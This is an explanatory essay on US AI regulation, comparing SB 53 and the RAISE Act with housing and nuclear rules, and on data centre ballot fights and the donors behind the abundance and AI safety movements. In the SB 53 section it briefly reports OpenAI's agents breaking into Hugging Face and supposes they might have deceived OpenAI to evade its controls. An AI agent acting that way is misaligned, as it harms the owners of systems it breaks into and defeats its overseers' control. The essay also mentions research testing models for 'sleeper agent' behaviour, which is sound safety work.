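Newsom signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, exactly a year later. It is a transparency law that requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, but not to get permission. It keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

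These large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. By the time they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results, and explain how much outside evaluators were involved. They normally send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any risk assessments of models they use internally every three months. Smaller frontier developers publish a much simpler report with facts such as the model's release date and intended uses.

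SB 53 doesn't ban the release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk. If a company promises in its plan not to release such a model, breaking the promise is illegal, but the company can change its plan as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Only the Attorney General can seek fines, which are capped at $1 million per violation, or 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest of the large developers. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

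The committee also noted that legislators had narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Most of the qualifying incidents involve death, injury or a billion dollars in damage. OpenAI's agents apparently caused no harm on that scale when they broke into Hugging Face. The incident might still count if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that clearly raised the risk of catastrophe. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, had a wider definition. It included unrequested behaviour by a model and serious failures of a company's controls, if they demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. It would probably have been easier to argue that OpenAI had to report the break-in under SB 1047 than under the law Newsom signed.

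In New York, Assemblyman Alex Bores sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025. It would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also required annual independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, only after legislators agreed to change it. She complained that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

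The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) sets out the final law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law copies most of SB 53 and drops the release ban and the compulsory audits. It is stricter than SB 53 in a few ways. Developers have 72 hours to report most incidents, and repeat violations carry penalties of up to $3 million each. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by the companies it regulates, will oversee the law.

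One clause looks more like a licence because it bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying their share of the office's costs. But the statement mainly covers the company's name, addresses, owners and contacts, and the law doesn't let the office judge the model before release. A company that fails to file can be fined $1,000 a day after a hearing, which adds up to $365,000 over a year.

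### How do the bills compare with housing and nuclear rules?

The table compares the final versions of the three AI bills with a nuclear licence and with the review of the flats in the opening example under the rules before the 2025 reforms.

| Rule | Permission before acting? | Who can sue? | Deadlines | What if the authority stays silent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental review of housing | Yes, from the city | Neighbours, unions, competitors and other objectors | 30 days to sue after approval is posted; the review itself often takes a year or more | The developer usually has to wait |
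| Nuclear licence | Yes, from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Affected people and groups can seek a hearing, then go to court | Disputed hearings usually 12 or 18 months under the newest rule | Nobody can build |
| SB 1047 | No, but release is illegal if the risk is unreasonable | The Attorney General; employees over retaliation | Compliance statement within 30 days after release; incidents within 72 hours | The developer can release the model |
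| SB 53 | No | The Attorney General; employees over retaliation | Risk summary by release; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | The developer can release the model |
| RAISE Act | No approval, but the developer must file a statement and pay a fee | The Attorney General; the law creates no private right to sue | Incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in danger; new statement every two years | The developer can release the model once it has filed and paid |

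Housing and nuclear projects can't start until officials approve them, so delay by officials favours a project's opponents. Under all three AI bills, there is no application for the state to decide, so delay by officials favours the developer, and the deadlines apply mostly to companies. The bills also don't let rival companies, neighbours or advocacy groups hold up a release by suing under them.

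SB 1047 comes closest to creating a veto point, since the Attorney General could have asked a judge to block a model's release. But the Attorney General is a single official, who would have had to make a case against the model in court, whereas almost anyone could hold up a block of flats.

RAISE's filing requirement is the clause most likely to become a veto point. The office decides the statement's form and required contents. An unfriendly office could keep sending the statement back as incomplete, as city planners can with a housing application. For now, the penalty is too small to give the office much leverage over a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

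### What the comparison leaves out

A law can slow people down without requiring permission, because someone has to write the safety plan, run the tests and answer the auditor. Anthropic wrote in a letter about SB 1047 that its own safety policy, which involved similar work, was a reasonable burden for any company able to spend over $100 million on training a model. If compliance cost $3 million, for example, it would add 3 per cent to the cost of the cheapest model covered. But Anthropic already had such a policy, so the rule would have cost it less than it would have cost a competitor without one.

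The effect of liability is harder to estimate. A company can't know in advance what a court will consider reasonable, so its lawyers may hold back a model that no official has objected to. Under SB 1047, courts were to consider, among other things, whether a developer's safety plan was better or worse than its competitors' plans. If one company adopted an expensive new precaution, the others might feel obliged to copy it, and standards could rise without any regulator raising them. But a company could also defend weak precautions by pointing out that its competitors' were no better.

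The uncertainty would have been worst for companies that let anyone download and modify their models. SB 1047's shutdown rule covered only copies the developer controlled. But the developer also had to consider whether other people's modified versions could cause critical harm, unless someone had spent enough on modifying a version to count as its developer. A company can't monitor what every user does with a downloaded model, so it might decide not to publish one. This is a strong objection from the progress side, because losing open models would hurt researchers and small firms that the bill didn't regulate.

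The comparison also covers the bills only as legislators passed them, and their requirements may ratchet up later. So far legislators have loosened them instead, since SB 53 is weaker than SB 1047 and the final RAISE Act is weaker than the original. But those changes happened while companies and governors could still threaten to block the bills, so they may not show what legislators will do once the laws are in force.

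Both laws leave some room for expansion. RAISE lets the New York office add reporting and publication requirements on its own. California officials must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions every year, but only the legislature can adopt them. SB 53 also states that smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and that "additional legislation may be needed". Legislators in either state would have to pass another law to require prior approval.

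### Who supported the bills?

People who agreed about housing were divided over SB 1047. Piper reported that two of the technology industry's best-known investors, Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz, which Marc Andreessen co-founded, condemned the bill. Zvi Mowshowitz and Scott Alexander, who both favour building much more housing, supported it because they thought AI's dangers were serious and the bill's requirements fairly light. Dean Ball had attacked the first version as a threat to open models and to AI development generally.

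The bill also divided people with little connection to either movement. Elon Musk said California should "probably" pass it, according to KQED. Nancy Pelosi, who then represented San Francisco in Congress, called it well-intentioned but ill-informed. She denied that she was trying to help her daughter, who might run against Wiener for Pelosi's seat.

Much of this opposition disappeared when Wiener gave up the release ban. After the veto of SB 1047, AI programmers at one house threw a party, where a guest said, "Thank god, AI is still legal." TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers* reported a much calmer reaction to SB 53. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and Meta called it a step towards the balanced regulation the company wanted. Ball also welcomed it. SB 53 is close to the policy Crawford had described, although it gives companies' safety plans legal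 force.

Newsom's record is better evidence than Wiener's against the theory that a single attitude toward progress explains a politician's positions on both housing and AI, because Newsom had less reason to defend either AI bill. He signed major housing reforms, vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53. A politician who only wanted to speed progress up or slow it down would not have treated the two AI bills so differently.

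### Polis and Colorado's AI law

Jared Polis, the Democratic governor of Colorado, is as keen to build housing as Newsom. In 2024 he signed laws that allowed more homes near transit, legalised small second homes on many plots and removed some parking requirements. That May he also signed one of the first broad state laws on AI, but he sent legislators a letter explaining his doubts.

Colorado's law addressed discrimination rather than catastrophes. It applied to AI systems that help make important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them, lend them money or rent them a home. Both the companies that built these systems and many of the businesses that used them had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Businesses also had to assess the effects of their systems and tell people when they used one. Polis worried that these requirements would burden an industry that was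 producing important technology, and he preferred a single federal approach. In August 2025 legislators postponed the law's start from February to the end of June 2026 to give themselves time to rework it.

His objections apply much more easily to this law than to SB 53, because far more businesses had to comply with it. A hospital or an employer in Colorado might have to comply because it used an ordinary AI tool, whereas SB 53 applies only to the handful of companies that train frontier models. Colorado let only its attorney general enforce the law, so it didn't allow private lawsuits like the ones from neighbours that housing reformers hate. Hammond proposes closer oversight at the frontier and deregulation elsewhere, which would keep something like SB 53 and drop much of Colorado's law.

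### Should federal law override the states?

Polis also supported a federal pause on state AI laws. Such a pause is a form of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. The Senate's version tied the ban to federal broadband money. Supporters argued that start-ups could not follow fifty sets of rules. Adam Thierer, who co-wrote the Abundance Institute's report on technopanic, had earlier proposed a similar "learning period" for AI.

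On 1 July 2025 the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. The margin exaggerates how popular state AI laws were. A compromise between Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn had just collapsed, and Cruz, who had led the campaign for the ban, voted to remove it once it was clear he would lose. Many senators were also thinking about laws that protect children and musicians, which have little to do with AI catastrophes.

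Trump then tried to act without Congress by signing an executive order in December 2025 that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money. Hochul signed RAISE a few days later, as the National Law Review noted. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration has to persuade judges that a particular law is invalid or persuade Congress to override it. In November 2026 the AI industry's main political network was still campaigning for a single federal law that would override state AI laws. SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law preempts it.

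Abundance writers can't oppose preemption in principle, because Wiener's housing laws, SB 35 and SB 79, use it to override cities that refuse to allow homes. SB 53 also stops California's cities and counties from passing their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risks. The movement likes to remove veto points by moving decisions to a higher level of government, and the same reasoning supports one national standard for AI.

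But SB 35 replaces local discretion with a state rule on what can be built. The 2025 ban would have removed state AI rules without replacing them. Someone who worries about fifty conflicting laws could support a federal version of SB 53. The ban made more sense for someone who wanted no special rules for AI, or thought Congress would write good ones within ten years. New York has also reduced the risk of conflict by copying California's definitions. To satisfy both states, a company would mostly need to meet New York's shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

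### Bores, Wiener and the super PACs

In 2026 both sponsors ran for Congress, and the AI industry's arguments about regulation moved into election campaigns. Much of the money came from super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The Leading the Future network opposes state regulation and wants a national framework. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that the network's main funders were Andreessen, his business partner Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman with his wife Anna, who gave $75 million in total. The rival Public First network supports binding safety rules, and Anthropic gave $40 million to the non-profit behind it.

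Leading the Future chose Bores as its first target. He was running in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th district on a platform that included compulsory independent safety tests and a possible "kill switch" for AI. The network spent over $8 million against him, while super PACs that favour AI safety spent more than $19 million to help him, including over $13 million from Public First's Democratic arm. With most votes counted, Micah Lasher had 39 per cent and Bores had 35 per cent, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*. CBS News' *Assemblyman Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic House primary in NY-12* (2026) projected Lasher as the winner.

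It is hard to tell what the money achieved, because Lasher was the favourite from the start. Hochul and the retiring congressman supported him, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent at least $10 million to help him. Bores's chance of winning on a prediction market rose from 10 per cent when Leading the Future entered the race to 31 per cent the day before the vote, so the attacks may have helped him by making him better known. Lasher also wasn't a clear ally of the industry. In his victory speech he told both groups of AI companies that he wouldn't take his cues from them.

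Wiener did better. The Los Angeles Times' *In race for Pelosi's seat, her famed political influence was a factor* (2026) reports that he finished first in the June primary for the seat, with an early lead of more than ten points, though Pelosi had endorsed his opponent Connie Chan. Chan, a progressive member of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors with union support, conceded on 4 November. With about 57 per cent of the vote counted, Wiener had 55 per cent and Chan 44, according to KTVU's *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race*.

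Nationally, AI-focused super PACs spent $72.3 million on the 2026 elections, by Gage's count on 6 November, and $44.4 million of that came from groups that wanted tougher rules. Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races it entered. The Democrats that Public First supported, including Wiener, won, but most of the Republicans it supported lost. Gage warns that many of these candidates might have had the same result without AI money, because Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that year.

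That national swing can't explain Wiener's victory, since both candidates were Democrats. But he was already well known and had a strong local base, so his win is weak evidence that voters wanted AI regulation or that Public First's support mattered. It does show that a politician can win in the city where OpenAI and Anthropic are based while campaigning for more housing and for AI rules. From January he will be able to vote on any federal bill that would override SB 53.

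## Are fights over data centres the housing fight again?

On the day San Francisco elected Wiener to Congress, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, the large buildings full of computers where companies train and run AI. The industry lost 40 of them.

A data centre developer needs land, zoning permission, a grid connection and often a new power line or power station. Local opponents can use the same hearings, zoning disputes and lawsuits that hold up apartment blocks. Abundance writers normally want to remove these obstacles. But data centres are used to build AI, which divides the movement, and someone who wants apartments approved quickly may not want the same for data centres that could train a dangerous AI.

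### How strong is the opposition?

Gallup first asked Americans about data centres in March 2026 and published the results in May in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*. Seventy-one per cent opposed building an AI data centre in their area, including 48 per cent who were strongly opposed, while 7 per cent were strongly in favour. In the same survey, 53 per cent opposed a local nuclear plant, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Not in my backyard*.

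Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply* (2026) found that opposition rose from 49 to 61 per cent in about four months. The increase probably has more to do with the buildings themselves than with fear of AI, because the share of Americans who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at 68 per cent over the same period. This is evidence against a popular explanation, which appears in Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026), that people who worry about AI have no other way to fight it. Fear of AI may still explain why so many people disliked data centres to begin with.

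National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports that voters favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Other trackers counted up to 46 measures, with nearly the same result. The New Republic's headline, *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban Them* (2026), is misleading. The measures varied widely, and many only set limits. The ten states also included North Dakota, where the industry won its only victory.

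The most common limit in the Midwest was a cap on electricity demand, typically 25 megawatts, roughly the average use of 20,000 American homes. A Kansas measure places a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can lift it. The Ohio cities of Urbana and Hubbard banned data centres outright, with 76 and 77 per cent of the vote, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*.

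It is unclear how much construction local opposition has stopped. Brookings cites a Data Center Watch count of 75 projects, worth $130 billion, that opponents blocked or delayed in the first three months of 2026. But Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 local bans had delayed only three projects. The first count covers every kind of local opposition and the second only formal bans, which may explain much of the difference. State law often protects projects that are already approved. Ohio voters passed about 20 restrictions, yet the state is due to host an 8-gigawatt OpenAI campus, 320 times the usual cap of 25 megawatts.

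Some governors have gone further than the towns. In July Kathy Hochul of New York announced the first statewide moratorium, and in August Greg Abbott of Texas paused grid approvals. Abbott's office said companies had asked to connect 474 gigawatts to the Texas grid, more than five times the state's record demand, and that data centres made up about 90 per cent of the requested capacity, The New Republic reported. Many of these projects will probably never be built, since developers often apply in several places before choosing a site. Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who wants an immediate moratorium, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026).

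### The case for building

The abundance argument begins with electricity. *Will the Data Center Boom Make the Climate Go Bust* (2026) cites a government laboratory's estimate that data centres could use 6.7 to 12 per cent of American electricity by 2028. Factories and electric cars also need more power. *The Law of Energy Abundance* (Klass and Appel, 2025) warns that demand is growing faster than supply in many regions, which threatens to raise prices and undermine the move to clean energy. An abundance writer would respond by calling for more power stations and transmission lines, which would also serve homes and factories.

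Faster permits would help. In November 2026 Congress was close to passing the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, a permitting bill that energy abundance campaigners had sought for years. The same reforms could help a solar farm as much as a data centre, though critics such as the AI Now Institute, in *Too Big to Fail*, call the abundance agenda "a very convenient tool" for AI companies that want more energy. But permits aren't the only bottleneck. The wait for a large gas turbine has grown from about three years to between five and seven, and no change in the law will shorten it quickly.

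Data centres can also bring in tax revenue. A county that taxes a $1 billion building at 1 per cent receives $10 million a year, and the building adds no children to local schools. But many states have given data centres generous tax exemptions, and a town that gives up most of the revenue has much less reason to accept the noise. Several legislatures are considering repealing the exemptions.

### What happens to electricity bills?

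The comparison with housing is hardest to make for electricity bills, because a new data centre can either raise or lower its neighbours' bills. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year to supply 10 billion kilowatt-hours, and a data centre then opens and uses another 2 billion a year. In the table, everyone pays the same price per kilowatt-hour and a household uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year.

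| Situation | Utility's yearly cost | Electricity sold (kWh) | Household's yearly bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data centre | $1 billion | 10 billion | $1,000 |
| Existing plants have room; extra fuel costs $80 million | $1.08 billion | 12 billion | $900 |
| The utility needs new plants and lines; extra cost is $300 million | $1.3 billion | 12 billion | $1,083 |
| The data centre closes, leaving $220 million a year to pay for them | $1.22 billion | 10 billion | $1,220 |

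In the second row, the data centre helps pay for power stations and lines that already exist. In the third, it forces the utility to buy expensive new ones. The last row is the worst for households because they pay for equipment the utility built for a customer that has since left.

A utility can avoid the last two outcomes by making the data centre pay for the new equipment under a long contract that still applies if the centre closes. Politicians are moving towards this. According to UA.News' *US voters backed restrictions on data centers in 40 votes*, President Trump has persuaded technology companies to sign a "ratepayer protection pledge", and Amy Acton, Ohio's governor-elect, wants companies to cover all the utility costs. Such a contract would protect households better than the pledge.

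It's hard to tell how much data centres have raised bills so far. Heatmap's *Trump’s Energy Policy Isn’t Just Dirty. It’s Expensive*, an opinion piece by a former White House climate adviser, says electricity prices had risen 13 per cent since Trump returned to office and that 16 per cent of households were behind on their bills. The adviser blames the administration for blocking wind, solar and batteries. The New Republic, which is hostile to data centres, says Americans may be blaming them for an energy shock caused by the war with Iran.

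Some data centres generate their own electricity, which should protect other customers. But many of them burn gas, and around a dozen gas plants planned for Texas data centres would emit over 100 million tons of carbon a year. The AI Now Institute advises towns to ban private power supplies where they can, and to approve data centres only where the local grid can cope. If a town does both and its grid is full, developers can't build data centres there at all, a situation familiar to housing developers.

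### Who gains and who loses?

An apartment block houses people who want to live in the area, while a data centre serves customers who could be anywhere and employs few people once it's finished. Building one OpenAI site in Abilene, Texas, took about 1,500 workers, but running it will take only about 100.

Housing shortages hurt poor people most because everybody needs a home and richer tenants can outbid them. A shortage of computing power would mainly raise the price of AI services, and businesses buy a large share of those. Poor households spend more of their income on electricity than rich ones, so they could lose more from a data centre that raises their bills than from more expensive AI services. The comparison would change if AI produced better medicines or cheaper legal advice and a lack of computers held it back. The benefits would then be large, but people all over the world would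 share them, and the town with the data centre would receive only a tiny part.

A shortage of data centres also enriches different people than a shortage of housing does. A homeowner who stops a block of flats may see their own house rise in value, which gives abundance writers a reason to distrust the objections. Residents who stop a data centre make no such profit. The National Law Review predicts that the gains will go to companies that already own data centres, because they will face less competition and may be able to charge higher rents.

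The opponents are also more varied than the usual picture of a few wealthy homeowners at a weekday meeting. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) describes the fight as part of a much older struggle against environmental racism, and traces it largely to Black-led groups in Memphis that challenged pollution from Elon Musk's xAI site. In Joliet, Illinois, where Black and Latino residents have long complained about pollution from warehouses and lorries, nearly 80 per cent of voters chose to restrict data centres. The New Republic's *What Bernie and AOC Get Wrong About Data Centers* finds similar opposition among Republicans and farmers, and argues that the people who will live with a decision should make it.

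The interstate highways may be a better comparison than housing. They benefited the whole country, while the people whose neighbourhoods they crossed suffered much of the harm. Klein and Thompson think the protesters of the 1960s had a valid complaint. The Federation of American Scientists' *Beyond Binary Debates*, which is sympathetic to abundance, also warns that a general theory of regulation "can’t be neatly extrapolated from urban zoning errors".

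The comparison with housing works better when every town refuses. One town's ban does little harm to the rest of the country, because a data centre for training AI can go almost anywhere. Data centres that answer users' questions need to be closer to those users, as Broadband Breakfast's *As AI Data Centers Surge, Builders Confront the Politics of Power* (2026) explains. But if all towns ban data centres, nobody can build one, even where the national benefit is much greater than the local harm. California had this problem with apartments, and Wiener's housing laws solved part of it by overriding the cities. A state could do the same for data centres, though overriding towns would be easier to justify if the companies first paid for the local damage.

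### The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill

Most local campaigns concern bills, water and land. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez also raised the fear of catastrophe. On 25 March 2026 they announced legislation for a national moratorium on AI data centres, which they described as a pause in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity" (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June.

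The text, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres, including those already under construction. The halt would last until Congress passed laws that did all of the following:

- required the federal government to review AI products and approve them before release as "safe and effective";
- prevented AI from displacing workers and shared the wealth it creates with the public;
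- kept new data centres from raising electricity bills or harming the environment, denied them subsidies, and required union jobs;
- let affected communities approve or reject each data centre.

The first condition is the pre-release approval that Crawford most opposes, and its wording resembles the standard for new drugs. Unlike SB 1047, it has no size threshold and would apply to AI products generally. The last condition would give every affected community a permanent veto. So the abundance movement's complaint about veto points applies to this bill, though it mostly didn't apply to Wiener's.

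The Associated Press reported in *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (PBS News, 2026) that the bill had little chance of passing.

### Would a moratorium make AI safer?

AI safety advocates disagree about moratoriums on data centres. Some welcome anything that slows AI companies down. Training a more powerful model usually takes more computing power, so a national halt in construction would eventually hold back the largest training runs and give researchers more time to work on safety. It would also be fairly easy to enforce, because building sites are more visible than training runs.

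Others object that most local restrictions have nothing to do with AI safety. A company could satisfy a town by installing quieter fans and recycling its water, then use the site to train any model it liked. A rejected developer can also build in the next county or another country.

The bill tries to prevent a move abroad by banning exports of AI computing hardware to any country without comparable laws. This answers part of the objection, because an American company couldn't just ship its chips to a data centre in the Gulf. But China makes some of its own chips and could keep building. The bill quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in support of a slowdown, but both made their support conditional on other countries slowing down too.

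Even a worldwide halt to data centre construction would be a crude way to slow AI development. Suppose a company uses 30 per cent of its computers for training and the rest to serve customers. It could double the computing power it spends on training without building anything, by cutting the share that serves customers from 70 to 40 per cent. People would then lose useful AI while the company continued the work that safety advocates fear most. Rodriguez's proposal, to halt only the training of more powerful models, would be harder to enforce but would target the danger directly.

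The safety advocates' allies in this fight also have different goals than they do. Gage credits the ballot victories to populists on the left and right, and says the left-wing populists think the problem is who controls AI, not the technology. Many of these allies might drop their opposition if companies agreed to pay higher taxes and everybody's electricity bills, even though this wouldn't make the AI any safer.

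Hochul's decisions show how separate the two causes can be. Seven months after she signed a version of the RAISE Act without its release ban, she stopped the construction of large data centres because of their electricity and water use. New York therefore restricts data centre construction more strictly than the release of AI models.

### Will the opposition spread?

Alex Trembath, who produces the Abundance conferences, fears that abundance could turn out to be a passing fashion whose factions fail to work together. Writing in Breakthrough Journal on 11 November 2026, eight days after the elections, he saw a sign of this in a public "turning against data centers as well as solar farms", and against new housing and aluminium smelters. He thinks the movement needs a large change in public attitudes to infrastructure, both to end the housing crisis and for what he calls "constructing the Machine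 God".

This resembles the single-dial theory, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed. The measure in Harwood, North Dakota, would have required public hearings for large industrial projects in general, so a campaign against data centres could easily have obstructed a factory. But Trembath also reports that Congress passed a major bipartisan housing law, the ROAD to Housing Act, and that states have passed hundreds of housing and energy permitting bills in the past two years. Legislators apparently didn't think voters who disliked data centres also wanted fewer homes.

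Abundance groups were due to discuss the movement's future at their third conference in December. If they defend every data centre as they would an apartment block, they may lose voters who would otherwise support new homes and power lines. They could instead support quick approval, under clear rules, for developers who pay for their own power and limit their noise and water use. That might satisfy many neighbours, but not people who think the AI running in the data centres could help to end the world.

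## Do funders and institutions explain who took which side?

Critics on the left argue that abundance groups rarely oppose data centres because technology billionaires fund the movement and want the data centres built. Some opponents of AI regulation make a similar argument about AI safety advocates and their donors. If funding determines these positions, organisations with the same donors should agree about AI, and people should change their views when they start taking a donor's money.

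### The Institute for Progress and the Abundance Institute

Alec Stapp and Caleb Watney founded the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, in January 2022. *Progress is a policy choice* (Stapp and Watney, 2022) described the institute's mission as accelerating scientific, technological and industrial progress "while safeguarding humanity's future". Effective altruists share the aim of safeguarding humanity's future, and the institute uses their test for choosing subjects, which is whether a problem is important, tractable and neglected.

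The institute names its donors on a web page also called *Progress is a policy choice*. They include Open Philanthropy, Arnold Ventures, the Alfred P. Sloan and Smith Richardson foundations, and the brothers Patrick and John Collison, who founded Stripe. The institute refuses money from companies and foreign governments, and most of its donors let it spend their grants as it likes. EA Forum's *Institute for Progress* also lists as donors Emergent Ventures, Cowen's grant programme, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire who gave heavily to EA causes before his conviction for fraud.

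Its AI proposals combine speed with caution. In 2025 it published "The Launch Sequence", a collection of projects that would use AI to advance science or protect people from AI's dangers. One would use AI to rewrite old, insecure software, and another would test models for hidden "sleeper agent" behaviour. The institute also argued against selling Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips to China. This approach is close to differential technology development, and it partly answers Crawford's complaint that advocates of that idea rarely say what to do.

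The Abundance Institute, which published the report on technopanic, is much more suspicious of caution. Its founder, Chris Koopman, is a lawyer who helped launch the Center for Growth and Opportunity at Utah State University in 2018. According to the University of Utah's *Abundance Institute brings optimistic view to U partnership*, he wants to recreate the conditions of the early 1990s, when the web was new and unregulated. He says his staff of 12 work on behalf of businesses that don't exist yet. They began with AI and energy. Koopman complains that new power plants take 5 to 15 years to get permits. The institute also aims to shape policy before new technologies become mainstream and to make the public more optimistic about them. Its staff have included Eli Dourado, who argued that housing and drug rules would limit the economic gains from AI.

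In March 2025 Chilson and Smith, the institute's heads of AI and energy policy, advised the Trump administration on its AI Action Plan. They wrote in *Comment on Request for Information* (2025) that the views were their own. The New Republic's *The Abundance Gang Has a Big AI Problem* reports that the institute later urged the White House to override all state AI regulation by executive order.

LittleSis' *Neil Chilson*, an entry in a database that tracks powerful people, calls the institute "Koch-backed", a reference to Charles Koch, an industrialist who funds many libertarian causes. The label comes from a critic, but Chilson's career makes it plausible. He led technology policy and related grant-making at Koch's philanthropic network before becoming the institute's head of AI policy, according to Stand Together's *Neil Chilson*.

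The two institutes differ as one would expect from their donors. The think tank funded by both effective altruists and progress enthusiasts wants to speed AI up and make it safer, while the one with libertarian backing wants governments not to interfere.

### Conservative money and preemption

The match is weaker among other groups on the right. Americans for Prosperity, Koch's main campaigning organisation, led a coalition that wrote to Congress on 28 January 2026. Its letter, *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), asked Congress to override certain state AI laws temporarily while it worked out a lasting national framework.

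The Foundation for American Innovation, which employs Samuel Hammond, wants the replacement at the same time. Its donors include the conservative Sarah Scaife and Bradley foundations, along with the Hewlett and Walton family foundations, according to LittleSis. In March 2026 the White House published a framework for overriding state AI laws, and the Foundation for American Innovation welcomed most of it. But its *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* (2026) criticized the framework for omitting transparency and safety testing requirements for frontier companies and protection for whistleblowers. The foundation wanted Congress to adopt national transparency rules "sooner rather than later", as California and New York had done. It also wanted more money for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that evaluates AI models.

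The foundation supports faster permits for data centres and their private power plants, and its infrastructure director has told Congress that data centres shouldn't need environmental review. But on transparency it is closer to Wiener than to groups that ask for preemption first. We can't tell which kind of preemption an organisation wants just from knowing that it has conservative donors.

### A donor to both movements

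Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is the hardest funder to reconcile with the idea that donors determine which side people take. It is among the largest funders of AI safety work, and it also funds much of the progress and abundance movements. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

*Announcing Our New $120M Abundance And Growth Fund* (Berger and Reid, March 2025) announced a commitment of at least $120 million over three years to speed up science and growth and lower the cost of living. Good Ventures promised half the money, and other private donors matched it. The New Republic reported that Patrick Collison gave the other $60 million, but Berger and Reid describe him as one of several donors and don't say how much he gave.

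The table compares the fund with Open Philanthropy's earlier grants and its spending on AI safety.

| Purpose | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Abundance and Growth Fund | At least $120 million | Three years from March 2025 |
| Housing reform, before the fund | Almost $27 million | 2015 to early 2025 |
| Science and innovation policy, before the fund | Over $20 million | 2021 to early 2025 |
| AI safety, all years | Over $336 million | To mid-2025 |
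| AI safety, one year | About $50 million | 2024 |

The AI safety figures are rough. They come from the reference site Longterm Wiki, which lists the $336 million as 12 per cent of a total above $4 billion, although it would be about 8 per cent of that total. Still, if the new fund spends evenly, it will give away about $40 million a year, not much less than Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety in 2024.

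The housing money helped Open New York, a group that campaigned for City of Yes, New York City's largest zoning reform since 1961. City planners expect the reform to add 80,000 homes over 15 years. The innovation money helped found the Institute for Progress. Open Philanthropy also supported Crawford's Roots of Progress early on, and in April 2025 it recommended $100,000 for that group's second conference, which had AI among its themes, according to Longterm Wiki's *Roots of Progress Institute*.

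One small grant links the two sides. Open Philanthropy's *Inclusive Abundance Initiative Abundance Conference* records $10,000 for the abundance movement's conference on scarcity in housing, energy and infrastructure, and lists the grant under the programme on risks from advanced AI.

Staff have also moved between the donor and the think tanks. Matt Clancy, who calculated the value of a pause in science, leads the Abundance and Growth Fund and used to work at the Institute for Progress, according to Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy's *Announcing the New Leader of Our Abundance and Growth Fund* mentioned that he was still a senior fellow there when he got the job. Caleb Watney left the institute in 2026 and now oversees both the fund and Coefficient Giving's work on American AI policy (Coefficient Giving's *Caleb Watney*). These ties are a reason to ask how independently the donor judges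 the institute's grant applications. They also make it hard to see the donor as funding only one side.

### How much comes from the technology industry?

Technology companies and investors also fund some of the movement. Two trade associations were among the sponsors of the 2025 Abundance conference. The Chamber of Progress has members including Andreessen Horowitz, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI, and the New American Industrial Alliance has members including Meta and the defence technology company Palantir. The conference's speakers included an Nvidia executive and Dean Ball, who had worked on Trump's AI Action Plan. Arnold Ventures, a frequent donor to abundance groups, belongs to the former energy trader John Arnold. He sits on Meta's board, partly to advise it on power for data centres.

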